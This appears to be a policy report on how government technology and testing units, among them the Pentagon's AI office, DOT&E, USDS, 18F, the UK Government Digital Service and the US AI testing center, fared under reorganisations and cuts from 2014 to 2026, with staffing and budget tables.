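The Defense Department opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to speed up the armed forces' use of AI. In 2022 it merged the center with three other bodies to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*, they were the Defense Digital Service, the Office of the Chief Data Officer and Advana, the department's data analytics program. Because AI depends on good data and software, the department wanted one senior official, answering to the deputy secretary, to be responsible for all three.

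That post changed hands often. Craig Martell, a technology executive, resigned in early 2024. Radha Plumb held the job from April 2024 until January 2025, and Douglas Matty took over that spring. By then many of the office's other staff were leaving too, including the officials in charge of analytics and of its large military experiments. One official told DefenseScoop that the office was "clearly in crisis" and attributed the departures partly to the Trump administration's staff cuts and partly to people's own choices.

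Officials were also considering a merger with the Defense Innovation Unit. Instead, in August 2025, the Pentagon moved the AI office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and it stopped reporting to the deputy secretary. The departures that DefenseScoop reported came before this change, so it can't have caused them. The change of president in January is a more likely cause.

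On November 13, 2026, the office became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term AI with "super intelligence". The department promised that existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The office also removed information from its website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by late November the leadership page named only two people, Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and Andy Mapes, the principal deputy. Earlier versions had named more. One page, CDAO's *Kaydee James*, introduced a chief of staff who had previously held the same job at the US DOGE Service, part of the administration's cost-cutting effort. Pentagon spokespeople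 did not give Vincent a current organization chart and would not confirm who ran Maven, the department's main AI software for commanders. An anonymous source said that Maven's program director had left that job and that several other senior posts were empty.

### Where the AI test team drops out of sight

The joint center had its own test and evaluation team under Jane Pinelis, who became chief of AI assurance in the merged office. (Assurance is the department's term for checking that a system works as intended.) The team wrote guidance and developed tools that the rest of the department could use to test AI. It had no legal power to stop the department from fielding a system, because the officials in charge of each program made that decision.

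By spring 2025, one deputy was responsible for both acquisitions and assurance, which could create a conflict because the same person had to buy AI quickly and find its flaws. The acting deputy, Bonnie Evangelista, was among those who left, and DefenseScoop found that the office had not publicly named a replacement.

Very little public information is available after that. A spokesperson did not disclose how many of the office's staff had accepted the administration's offers to leave, and the press accounts don't count the testers separately. A February 2025 organization chart from CDAO (2025) lists "Responsible AI" but doesn't show how many people work there or whether anyone has to follow their advice. The website, as of November 2026, doesn't show who is in charge of testing or whether the office still has a test team. Newsroom America summarized the renamed office's duties as getting AI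 tools to the troops "at speed and scale" and didn't mention testing them.

The testers may still be there and doing good work, but an outsider can't confirm even that the unit exists, which is the first test of survival.

### The Defense Digital Service

More is known about what happened to the Defense Digital Service, another team in the 2022 merger. The department created it in 2015 as its own branch of the US Digital Service, the White House's technology team. GovConWire's *Jennifer Hay Appointed Director of Defense Digital Service* (2023) described it as a rapid response team of engineers, data scientists, product managers and designers who used private-sector tools.

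The team lasted about three years after the AI office absorbed it. In August 2023 Jennifer Hay, who had joined that January as principal deputy, became the team's director. The previous director moved to a strategy job in the AI office's algorithmic warfare section. A large host can offer moves like that, which may keep a good person in government but take a leader away from the unit.

In April 2025 nearly all of the service's 14 employees resigned. Chatterjee, in *Pentagon’s ‘SWAT team of nerds’ resigns en masse* for Politico, attributed the resignations to pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, then led by Elon Musk. Eleven employees took the administration's deferred resignation offer, which let federal workers stop working but stay on the payroll for some months. Hay planned to leave by May 1, and the other two also intended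 to go, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Innovation Unit Collapses as Staff Resigns Due to DOGE*.

Hay said the team had stayed because its members expected DOGE, which had promised to modernize government technology, to call on them. DOGE largely ignored them, according to Republic World. Hay described the choice as "either we die quickly or we die slowly", a remark that The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE* quoted from Politico.

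The timing suggests that politics, rather than the 2022 merger, caused the team's collapse. The team worked inside the AI office for three years, then collapsed within months of a change of administration. The AI office was losing senior people at the same time, for some of the same reasons. The Defense Department approved about 22,000 employees for the first round of deferred resignations alone. Still, the merger may have made the team easier to lose. A Pentagon spokesperson suggested that the AI office would absorb the team's functions, so none of them formally had to end, although almost nobody who had done the work would remain.

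The resignations are also an extreme case of colleagues leaving together, since all 14 people planned to go within weeks of one another.

### An office created to deliver bad news

DOT&E had far more legal protection. Congress created it because lawmakers thought the military services were not testing their own weapons properly and that Congress wasn't getting the information it needed. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

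The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Staff called action officers each follow a set of weapons programs. They review the services' test plans, which the director can reject, and analyze the results to judge whether a weapon is effective (it can do its job in realistic conditions), suitable (it is reliable enough and troops can maintain it) and survivable (it can withstand attack, including cyberattack). By law, the office must assess a major weapon before full production begins. The department can still buy a weapon that did badly, but it can't easily claim it didn't know about the problems.

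### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted the senior leader separately, for a total of 46.

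Everyone else was to receive a layoff notice within seven days. Hegseth put all of the office's senior executives on leave immediately and ended its contractor support within the same week. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, but only with a review by the deputy secretary. Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties.

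Hegseth said he made the cuts because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is more than $3 million for each of the roughly 96 civilian posts he cut, so most of the savings had to come from contracts and programs rather than salaries.

Estimates of the cut range from about half the office to three-quarters, because people counted different things. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The 2025 Military Times story put the whole staff at 94, military included. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the authorized civilian posts:

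| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89 rather than 126, possibly because it leaves out posts in parts of the office that no longer exist. The partial recovery by January was very uneven. Cyber assessment had regained nine of its ten posts, while land warfare had five of its 19. The total of 45 civilian posts does not show this difference, which matters a great deal for the independent assessment of new armored vehicles.

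DOT&E lost AI testing capacity in the reorganization, which abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The directorate's acting head and DOT&E's software and AI adviser had been among the sponsors of *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024), which dealt with testing AI and other systems that change after delivery. DOT&E had prepared a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, and it now plans to overhaul its manuals without that directorate.

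Some AI testing continued. During fiscal year 2025 the office started a project to write and test procedures for military staff who use language models to summarize documents. The aim was to make sure that saving time didn't reduce accuracy.

### The argument over the cuts

Hegseth made the broader case at the National War College in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops can also die when testing delays a weapon, and buyers who accept more flaws may get useful equipment to them sooner. The former defense officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts might speed up fielding, but objected that the department would lose the one participant with no stake in a weapon's success. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed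 Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging".

A year later GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Action officers had more programs to watch, often in fields they didn't know well, and expertise in electronic warfare was especially scarce. The office's list of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Even so, programs per authorized civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the order to 5.8 when the office had 30 posts, and were still at about 3.8 after the partial recovery. These ratios exclude military staff and contractors.

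The list is shorter partly because some programs had finished testing, the department had canceled others, and DOT&E merged several entries to reflect how it already worked, which makes it weaker evidence of lost oversight. But the office also decided that some programs no longer needed its attention, and having only a third of its former staff gave it a strong reason to do so.

The office also lost support that the order's drafters may have considered overhead. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, managed the office's raw test data, so ending the contract left action officers without proper access to it for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. An AI testing unit could similarly lose access to past results stored on a contractor's system or to secure rooms borrowed from its host.

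The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equivalent in rank to a two-star general. They had given the office more equal standing with the officers who ran weapons programs and provided continuity when directors and administrations changed. After the order, action officers without supervisory rank took on the deputies' roles as well as their own work.

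GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the smaller office had missed. Its warning that this could happen rests largely on interviews with action officers, who have an interest in a larger staff. The data on staff positions and programs support their account of the workload but don't measure how much worse the resulting evaluations are.

### The reports since the cut

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for the year before allow a rough comparison of what the office produced:

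| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test plans approved | 65 | 87 |
| Reports published | 47 | 43 |
| Reports that evaluated a system | 29 | 28 |
| Systems judged effective | 7 of 13 | 4 of 11 |
| Systems judged suitable | 7 of 12 | 3 of 13 |
| Systems judged survivable | 3 of 11 | 6 of 12 |

Output barely fell, but eight months of fiscal year 2025 came before the order, and many of the evaluations must have drawn on work by people who had since left. The increase in approved test plans could mean that the remaining staff worked faster or looked at each plan less closely.

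DOT&E reached a judgment on effectiveness in 11 of its 28 evaluations in 2025, compared with 13 of 29 the year before, which gives some indication of how deep the evaluations were. In ten of the 2025 reports it lacked the data for a full assessment, usually because the weapon was still in early testing, so the gap reflects the limits of the testing as much as those of the office.

The office also remained critical of the services' systems. It judged only four of 11 (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. The drop could easily be chance, because if the true rate were still 53%, four or fewer of 11 systems would pass about one time in five. But it is at least some evidence that the acting director, who sent the findings to Congress in March 2026, was still willing to report unwelcome results.

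Those findings then became harder for the public to get. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to the watchdog group POGO, the Pentagon described this as "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". But the reports were unclassified, and the law requires an unclassified version. POGO found that the files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses, and republished them. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had demanded an explanation from Hegseth.

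Fiscal year 2026 was the first full year under the smaller staff. If the office keeps to its recent schedule, its report on that year will reach Congress in early 2027.

### What the statute protected

The weapons testers' statute preserved the director's title, legal duties and annual report, but it did not give the director control over the number of posts, the deputies' rank or the contracts. GAO asked whether the director had enough authority over staffing to carry out the oversight Congress expected.

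Hegseth also used the statute to decide what to cut, ordering the office to deliver its "core statutory function" and eliminate whatever the law didn't require. But the law was outdated. The director's formal mandate does not include the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons that skips many of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to watch these programs more closely, yet by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its list. Action officers worried that the services could choose this route to avoid testing.

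Oversight of the middle tier was incomplete even before the cuts. In 2024 DOT&E reviewed test strategies for 45 of the 97 middle-tier programs. The other strategies were unfinished or the services hadn't made them available. An AI testing unit's oversight could also be incomplete if its statute named the kinds of model or danger that mattered when it passed, because a later minister could keep the tests for those and cut work on newer models and dangers.

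Congress used its legal relationship with the office to resist the order. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. An instruction accompanying that year's spending law gave the office 60 days to report on the effects of the reorganization, but the office had not reported by May 2026. Warren and Norcross argued in August that GAO's findings showed the department wasn't meeting the funding requirement. These measures have not restored the lost posts so far.

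The statute did make the damage visible. The director must report to Congress, which gives outsiders a yearly count of evaluations. A Senate committee also asked GAO to review the reorganization, and GAO's report shows which specialties lost posts. The AI office's testers had no similar duty to report to Congress, so their team could shrink or disappear without anyone having to announce it.

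## The US Digital Service, 18F and the UK Government Digital Service

The Pentagon's weapons testers kept their director and annual report because a statute required both, but no such law protected the civilian digital units that British and American leaders set up from 2011 onward. These were small groups of software engineers, designers and product managers whose job was to repair government websites and computer systems. Like the AI testing units, they recruited from technology companies on special terms and relied on the support of a few powerful people.

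Amanda Clarke's *Digital government units* (2020) compares six government digital teams, including the US Digital Service, its sister team 18F and Britain's Government Digital Service. They worked in similar ways, designing around users' needs and releasing software in small steps, but had different amounts of power over departments. Ines Mergel's *Digital service teams in government* (2019) describes such teams as working outside the office of the chief information officer, who normally runs an agency's technology. This position let them avoid slow procedures but gave established officials a reason to resent them.

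### How the US Digital Service worked

The Obama administration founded the US Digital Service (USDS) in August 2014, after Healthcare.gov, the website for buying health insurance, failed at its launch. USDS belonged to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the Executive Office of the President. Its first head, Mikey Dickerson, came from Google.

A special hiring authority let the U.S. Digital Service (USDS) recruit without the usual competitive examination. Its *USDS 2024 Impact Report* (2024) describes the staff as technology professionals on short-term appointments. The standard term was two years, and many recruits took a large pay cut. Because few people could stay long, a new administration could change most of the staff within a few years through hiring alone.

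USDS put small teams inside existing agency programs, usually with the agency's agreement. Some teams stayed two weeks to diagnose a problem and others stayed for months, according to USDS's *High Priority Projects*. They helped build online passport renewal, the site for ordering free COVID-19 tests, and Direct File, the tax agency's free filing system.

USDS deliberately let agencies take the credit, as staff explained in Scripps News' *Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service*. That probably made agencies more willing to cooperate, but USDS also gave up much of the public reputation that, in Carpenter's theory, protects an agency.

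*Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016) gave Congress the early results of a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Managers on nine of 13 USDS projects were satisfied with USDS's help, and the other four didn't respond. But USDS had set performance measures for only one of its goals. GAO also examined four agencies that had or were setting up their own digital teams. Only one had defined how its team related to the chief information officer.

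Slodysko and Tau (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* that USDS won disputes with such officials because it acted on behalf of the White House. USDS kept that backing the first time the presidency changed parties, in 2017. President Trump left it in place, and a White House office under Jared Kushner supported its work.

### January and February 2025

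On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed the order *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025). It renamed USDS the US DOGE Service and made the unit's head report to the White House chief of staff. It also created a temporary organization inside the unit, due to end on July 4, 2026, to pursue the president's "DOGE agenda". Agencies had to give the unit "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems, whereas the old service had mostly relied on cooperation.

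*Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a former employee who remembered thinking, "This has to be a joke." Others were cautiously optimistic because the newcomers also came from technology companies and said they wanted to modernize government software.

The next day, DOGE representatives began interviewing the staff in 15-minute slots. Some interviewers wouldn't give their full names. Staff recalled questions about political loyalty and which colleagues were worth keeping, but few questions that could have shown whether someone was good at the job. The acting head, Ted Carstensen, left on February 6, and for almost three weeks the White House did not say who was in charge.

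On February 14 dozens of USDS staff lost their jobs. *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) quotes an unsigned email telling one of them that USDS "no longer has a need for your services" because of changes to its mission. Two days later, DOGE began integrating the remaining staff into its own work, according to the staff's account in *21 employees of department renamed DOGE resign* (Steakin, Faulders and Scott, 2025).

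Twenty-one of them resigned together on February 25. "We will not lend our expertise to carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions," they wrote in a letter quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025). A White House spokesman responded that career staff who didn't align with the president or DOGE were not welcome. The same day, the White House named Amy Gleason, a health technology executive who had worked at USDS before, as acting administrator.

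Of the roughly 40 people dismissed on February 14, only one was an engineer. The rest worked in roles such as design, product management, personnel and contracting. Eleven days later, another 21 people resigned, including engineers and data scientists the new leadership had wanted to keep.

The published headcounts conflict:

| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | More than 160 | Scripps News |
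| After the dismissals of February 14 | About 65 | Slodysko and Tau |
| After the resignations of February 25 | About 44 | Slodysko and Tau, by subtraction |
| March 14, 2025 | 79 | Scripps News |
| April 2026 | About 90 | FedScoop |

Slodysko and Tau's numbers imply about 105 staff before the dismissals, well below the 160 that insiders gave Scripps News. Some people had accepted the government's deferred resignation offer by then, and the two sources may have counted them, or the newcomers, differently. By either count, USDS lost between half and three-fifths of its staff. The two agriculture research agencies lost a similar share when their jobs moved to Kansas City, but USDS lost its staff in less than two months and without requiring anyone to relocate.

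### Why closeness to the president gave no protection

USDS was already part of the Executive Office of the President, so its collapse is poor evidence about what happens when a large department absorbs a small team, and better evidence about whether being close to the president protects one. The order took USDS out of the budget office and gave its head a shorter reporting line, which advocates of small expert units often request. One former employee told Scripps News that DOGE's leaders "just wanted the container", meaning the White House email addresses and physical access.

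The qualities that made USDS effective therefore also made it worth taking over. An AI testing unit is similarly valuable because it has access to unreleased models and working relationships with the companies that make them. Officials who wanted that access for another purpose might prefer to take over an existing unit rather than build their own.

In their letter, the 21 staff objected to DOGE's work and the risks to sensitive data, not to the new reporting line. The change of mission seems to have mattered most, as Hannan and Freeman's ranking would predict, so the service might have lost far fewer people if it had started reporting to the White House but kept its old mission. The new reporting line, the new mission and the dismissals all came with the change of administration, so their effects can't be completely separated in this case.

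The move also reduced what outsiders could find out. In March 2025 the unit refused a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records, arguing that its head now reported to the president's chief of staff. One federal judge ordered DOGE to comply with such requests. A testing unit inside a president's office could make the same claim about its records, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether it had softened its findings.

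### The renamed service in 2026

The permanent half of the US DOGE Service outlived the temporary half. Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025) reported that the two halves barely worked together in July 2025 and that recruiters were approaching former federal staff. In FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026), Chase Ausley, one of the unit's directors, said it had about 90 people by April 2026 and expected to reach 100 within a month or so. Ausley described its work as helping agencies with technology strategy.

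Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026) found that the unit had largely continued the same sort of projects as USDS, and that Gleason cited passport renewals and veterans' benefits as achievements of 2025. A former USDS engineer called it "laughable" to build a legacy on work done in previous eras. In May 2026 Gleason told an industry audience that efficiency meant making government easier to use, a message that Government Executive (2026) traced to the original service.

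The unit's headcount had recovered to between 56% and 86% of its former level, depending on which starting figure is right. Neither percentage measures how much experience it regained, because Ausley's estimate doesn't separate people who were there before 2025 from recent recruits. Turnover among the newcomers was also high. Of the 206 DOGE personnel GAO identified in the Executive Office of the President, at least 128 had left by the end of January 2026.

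The temporary organization reached its end date in July. Bogardus and Waldman (2026), in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*, wrote that the permanent service "appears here to stay", with a budget request of $35 million. Gleason had by then taken another job, running a health technology office. House appropriators wanted quarterly reports on the service's hires and on staff it lends or transfers to other agencies. The reports would give outsiders a regular count of these staff, which they lacked in early 2025.

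### 18F and the cost of paying its own way

18F is comparable to a testing unit absorbed into a large agency. It was part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing. Its engineers and designers built software for other agencies and taught them how to buy it better. In March 2016 it had 173 staff, 162 of them hired under a special authority for terms of up to two years, which GSA could renew once.

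GSA repeatedly moved 18F within the agency. Its administrator first placed the project under the Federal Acquisition Service, GSA's purchasing arm, then moved it to an office for citizen services in November 2013, before it had a public name. In May 2016 it became part of a new Technology Transformation Service. GSA put that service under the Federal Acquisition Service in 2017, which returned 18F to its original parent organization.

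Throughout, 18F drew on a revolving fund, a pool of money that GSA refills by charging other agencies for goods and services. The founders chose the fund because it could support the team through changes of administration, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016). But using the fund required 18F to recover all its costs from its clients. The inspector general opened the evaluation after several senior GSA officials complained about how 18F was managed, and found that 18F had no workable plan to break even.

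| Fiscal year | Revenue 18F forecast | Revenue earned | Spending | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.8 million | None | $8.7 million | $8.7 million |
| 2015 | $32.6 million | $22.3 million | $31.8 million | $9.5 million |
| 2016, first nine months | $84.2 million for the full year | $27.8 million | $41.3 million | $13.5 million |

The evaluation attributed the losses to fast hiring, forecasts that were always too high, and time that 18F couldn't charge to anyone. Nextgov's *Audit* (2016) reported that staff spent more than half their hours on such work, including outreach and branding. The losses also matter legally, because if 18F undercharged a client, GSA could in effect be adding to a budget that Congress had set for another agency.

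In 18F's defense, it was two years old and the losses came to about 2.5% of the fund's balance. Managers on 23 of the 32 projects GAO surveyed were satisfied with its work, and three were moderately dissatisfied. 18F's leaders told Congress they expected to cover their costs in 2019, according to Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016).

Full cost recovery changes what a technical team can afford to do. The price at which it breaks even is:

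break-even hourly rate = cost per paid hour ÷ share of hours billed

If an engineer costs $100 per paid hour, including overheads, a team that bills 70% of its hours must charge $143 an hour to break even. A team that bills half its hours must charge $200, and one that bills 40% must charge $250. 18F's top rate in 2016 was $205. At its prices and costs that year, it needed about 49% more billable work to break even, so a team billing half its hours would have had to bill nearly three-quarters of them. The quickest way to bill more hours is to cut work that no client has ordered, such as training, shared tools and written guidance.

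In an AI testing unit, that would mean new test methods, human baselines and evaluations of models that nobody has asked about. Fees also make a unit depend on its largest customer. For 18F, that was its parent agency, GSA, which accounted for about a third of the value of its agreements.

18F lasted almost eight years after the 2017 absorption, which is too long to blame the absorption for its end. According to Biometric Update's *Chaos and consequences in Trump's government-wide digital overhaul*, about 70 staff learned from an internal memo in the early hours of Saturday, March 1, 2025, that their jobs had been cut. A month earlier Musk, who had called the group "far left", posted that it "has been deleted". Former employees said they lost access to their systems without notice and could not hand over their projects.

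18F's fall from 173 people to about 70 suggests that the team had been shrinking within GSA, though GSA had also moved products such as cloud.gov out of 18F and run them separately. The fund kept 18F running through two changes of the party in power, as its founders intended. But it could not protect 18F from an administration that wanted to close it, because no statute required GSA to have such a team.

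### The Government Digital Service after its patrons left

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) was the model for much of the US Digital Service and 18F. The coalition government founded it in the Cabinet Office in 2011, after a review by the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox. Francis Maude, the minister responsible for GDS, wanted to cut the cost of government technology. Its head was Mike Bracken, who had run digital development at the Guardian.

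Maude gave GDS unusual powers for a small team. GDS replaced departments' separate websites with a single one, GOV.UK, and set a standard that new online services had to meet before the public could use them. It also reviewed departments' technology spending and could hold up projects it thought wasteful. This control over spending made GDS harder for departments to ignore than a team that could only give advice.

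Rainer Kattel and Ville Takala used GDS as their case in *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector* (2021). A dynamic capability, a term from business research, is an organization's ability to renew its own routines as conditions change. GDS had to build that ability in its own staff, which required good recruits and freedom from normal procedure. It then had to spread the ability to departments that had outsourced most of their technology for years, which required someone senior enough to overrule any that were reluctant.

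Maude left the Cabinet Office in May 2015. Bracken resigned that summer, and several senior colleagues also left. That November the Treasury still announced £450 million for GDS over four years, but GDS became less able to make departments do things. Its identity-checking system, Verify, was supposed to have 25 million users by 2020 and had 3.6 million in February 2019, according to the National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog. Several departments had built or kept their own systems.

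Losing its patron is the obvious explanation for GDS's decline, but there are others. GDS had finished the easier work, such as combining websites, and had moved on to problems that involved departments' old databases. Verify also had technical problems and failed to confirm the identity of many people who tried it. By then departments had hired their own digital staff, partly thanks to GDS, and had less need of a central team. The timing suggests that GDS lost authority because it lost its patron, and that particular projects failed for the other reasons.

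Later governments repeatedly reorganised GDS. In 2021 the Cabinet Office gave strategy and standards to a new Central Digital and Data Office and left GDS to run products. In July 2024 a new Labour government moved both to the science department, and in 2025 it merged them, along with i.AI and other digital teams, under the GDS name, reversing the 2021 split. The culture department took over GDS in July 2026, becoming its third parent department in about two years.

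That sequence fits the Finnish newspaper study's finding that one change makes another of the same type more likely. GDS has kept its name and main products through every move. It is too early to tell whether its specialists will stay in a department with little experience of running technology.

### What the units' patrons explain

Each of the three units gained its influence from a senior sponsor. When that support ended, GDS lost mainly its authority, while USDS lost most of its staff. 18F, which was further from the White House, survived the first Trump administration but closed during the second.

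Both American units came through 2017 intact but not 2025. The president was the same, so the party in power can't explain the difference. The people around him wanted something different from technologists in 2025, which the statistical studies of agency survival don't record. A unit's choice of host also gives it only limited protection from such a change. USDS in the White House and 18F in a large purchasing agency lost most of their people within about two weeks of each other, and the Defense Digital Service, in the Pentagon, lost most of its people in April.

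### Rebuilding with the Tech Force

The same administration soon found that it needed technologists. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, launched the US Tech Force to place people early in their careers in agencies for two years. Its first cohort was meant to have 1,000 members. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that 10 had started work in May 2026, about 60 in June and about 500 in November.

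By May the program had hired roughly 200 people, but 95% of them were still waiting to start, so a lack of recruits was not the main problem. The Energy Department's chief information officer said onboarding took too long even when candidates were ready. Another official wrote in an August post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and went on temporary leave because of it. The personnel agency says it will reach its goal. A testing unit that had to rebuild could expect a longer wait, because many of its recruits would also need security clearances.

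The Tech Force also hires a different kind of person from those who left. Ausley said the US DOGE Service hires mid-career staff who can plan and run projects, while the Tech Force recruits beginners. The service helps to interview some of them. Five hundred junior engineers may write a lot of useful code, but they can't immediately replace someone who knows why a benefits system rejects valid claims.

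Older routes into government have continued alongside it. Robles (2026) reports in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* that the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026. Fellows serve two-year terms, so agencies will lose the gains unless they can keep the people they like. A House bill described by Newhouse (2026) in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* would give such fellows a faster route to permanent positions.

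### Where the people and methods went

Some of the people who left these units continued to work on public services elsewhere. Bracken and other former GDS leaders founded Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments, and another GDS official, Paul Shetler, went to Australia in 2015 to lead a similar unit there. Former 18F staff started Skylight, a company that builds government software. A former USDS member led Colorado's state digital service. These examples don't show what share of the hundreds of alumni did the same, and the original units still lost the capacity these people had provided.

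Methods were easier to transfer than staff, as with the Defense Innovation Unit's way of writing contracts. GDS published its code, and Canada's government adapted GOV.UK Notify, a tool for sending official texts and emails. After GSA closed 18F, former staff put its guides to buying and building software back online. An AI testing unit could also publish its test software, except for the parts that would help an attacker.

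Published tools still need people to maintain them. 18F and USDS created the US Web Design System, a set of ready-made components for federal websites, and it outlasted both teams in their original form. By September 2026 officials had changed its leadership, introduced AI tools and excluded outside contributors. Dozens of software developers warned GSA that the websites relying on the system were "in jeopardy", according to FedScoop's *Websites 'in jeopardy' amid U.S. Web Design System takeover, coalition tells GSA* (2026).

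## The US AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The cost-cutting drive that emptied the US Digital Service in early 2025 also threatened the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute and later renamed CAISI. The unit survived, kept respected experts and later signed agreements with more AI companies. But it lost two directors in 2026, and by that autumn it was unclear whom its officials answered to and how much they could publish.

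### Creation and the threatened cuts

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. The department placed it inside NIST, its measurement and standards agency. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the institute to an executive order Biden had issued that year. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department kept it running, but it had no basis in statute.

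The center's first two agreements gave it access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results. Officials could therefore decide from the start whether to publish them.

In early 2025 the institute was absent from an international AI summit in Paris. It also narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Axios reported that both Republicans and Democrats considered its work important, which may have helped save it.

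### A new name and a longer list of duties

In May 2025, Axios reported that the center would be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the announcement gave the center largely the same duties as before. The name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June did not include the word "safety". Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

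The center stayed within NIST and became the AI industry's main point of contact in government, according to slides from NIST (2025). The same slides show that NIST itself was unsettled. Its director, chief financial officer and chief counsel were all acting, so temporary officials held the posts that control a unit's money and legal agreements.

The new mission seems to have changed the center's language more than its technical work, although Hannan and Freeman's theory treats a new mission as the most disruptive change an organization can make. The center published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and issued draft guidance on testing methods over the following months. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set a deadline of the end of March 2026 for comments on one draft. The center also agreed to help the General Services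 Administration evaluate AI systems the government was thinking of buying.

The larger change was to the center's workload. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked it to recruit frontier AI experts, develop tests and standards, monitor new models from the US and abroad, and share the results. These recommendations were not legally binding, so the center could fall behind on them without breaking any law.

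### What the budget figures mean

Published figures for the center's budget vary widely because some describe money it has and others describe money it might need or receive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, collected most of them and estimated that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Dividing each budget by that figure gives a rough upper limit on how many technical staff the center could employ if it spent nothing on computing or outside contracts.

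| Yearly amount | What it is | Most technical staff it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | 29 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | 43 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a "limited" center | 74 |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal year 2027 | 77 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for every relevant task in the AI Action Plan | 240 |

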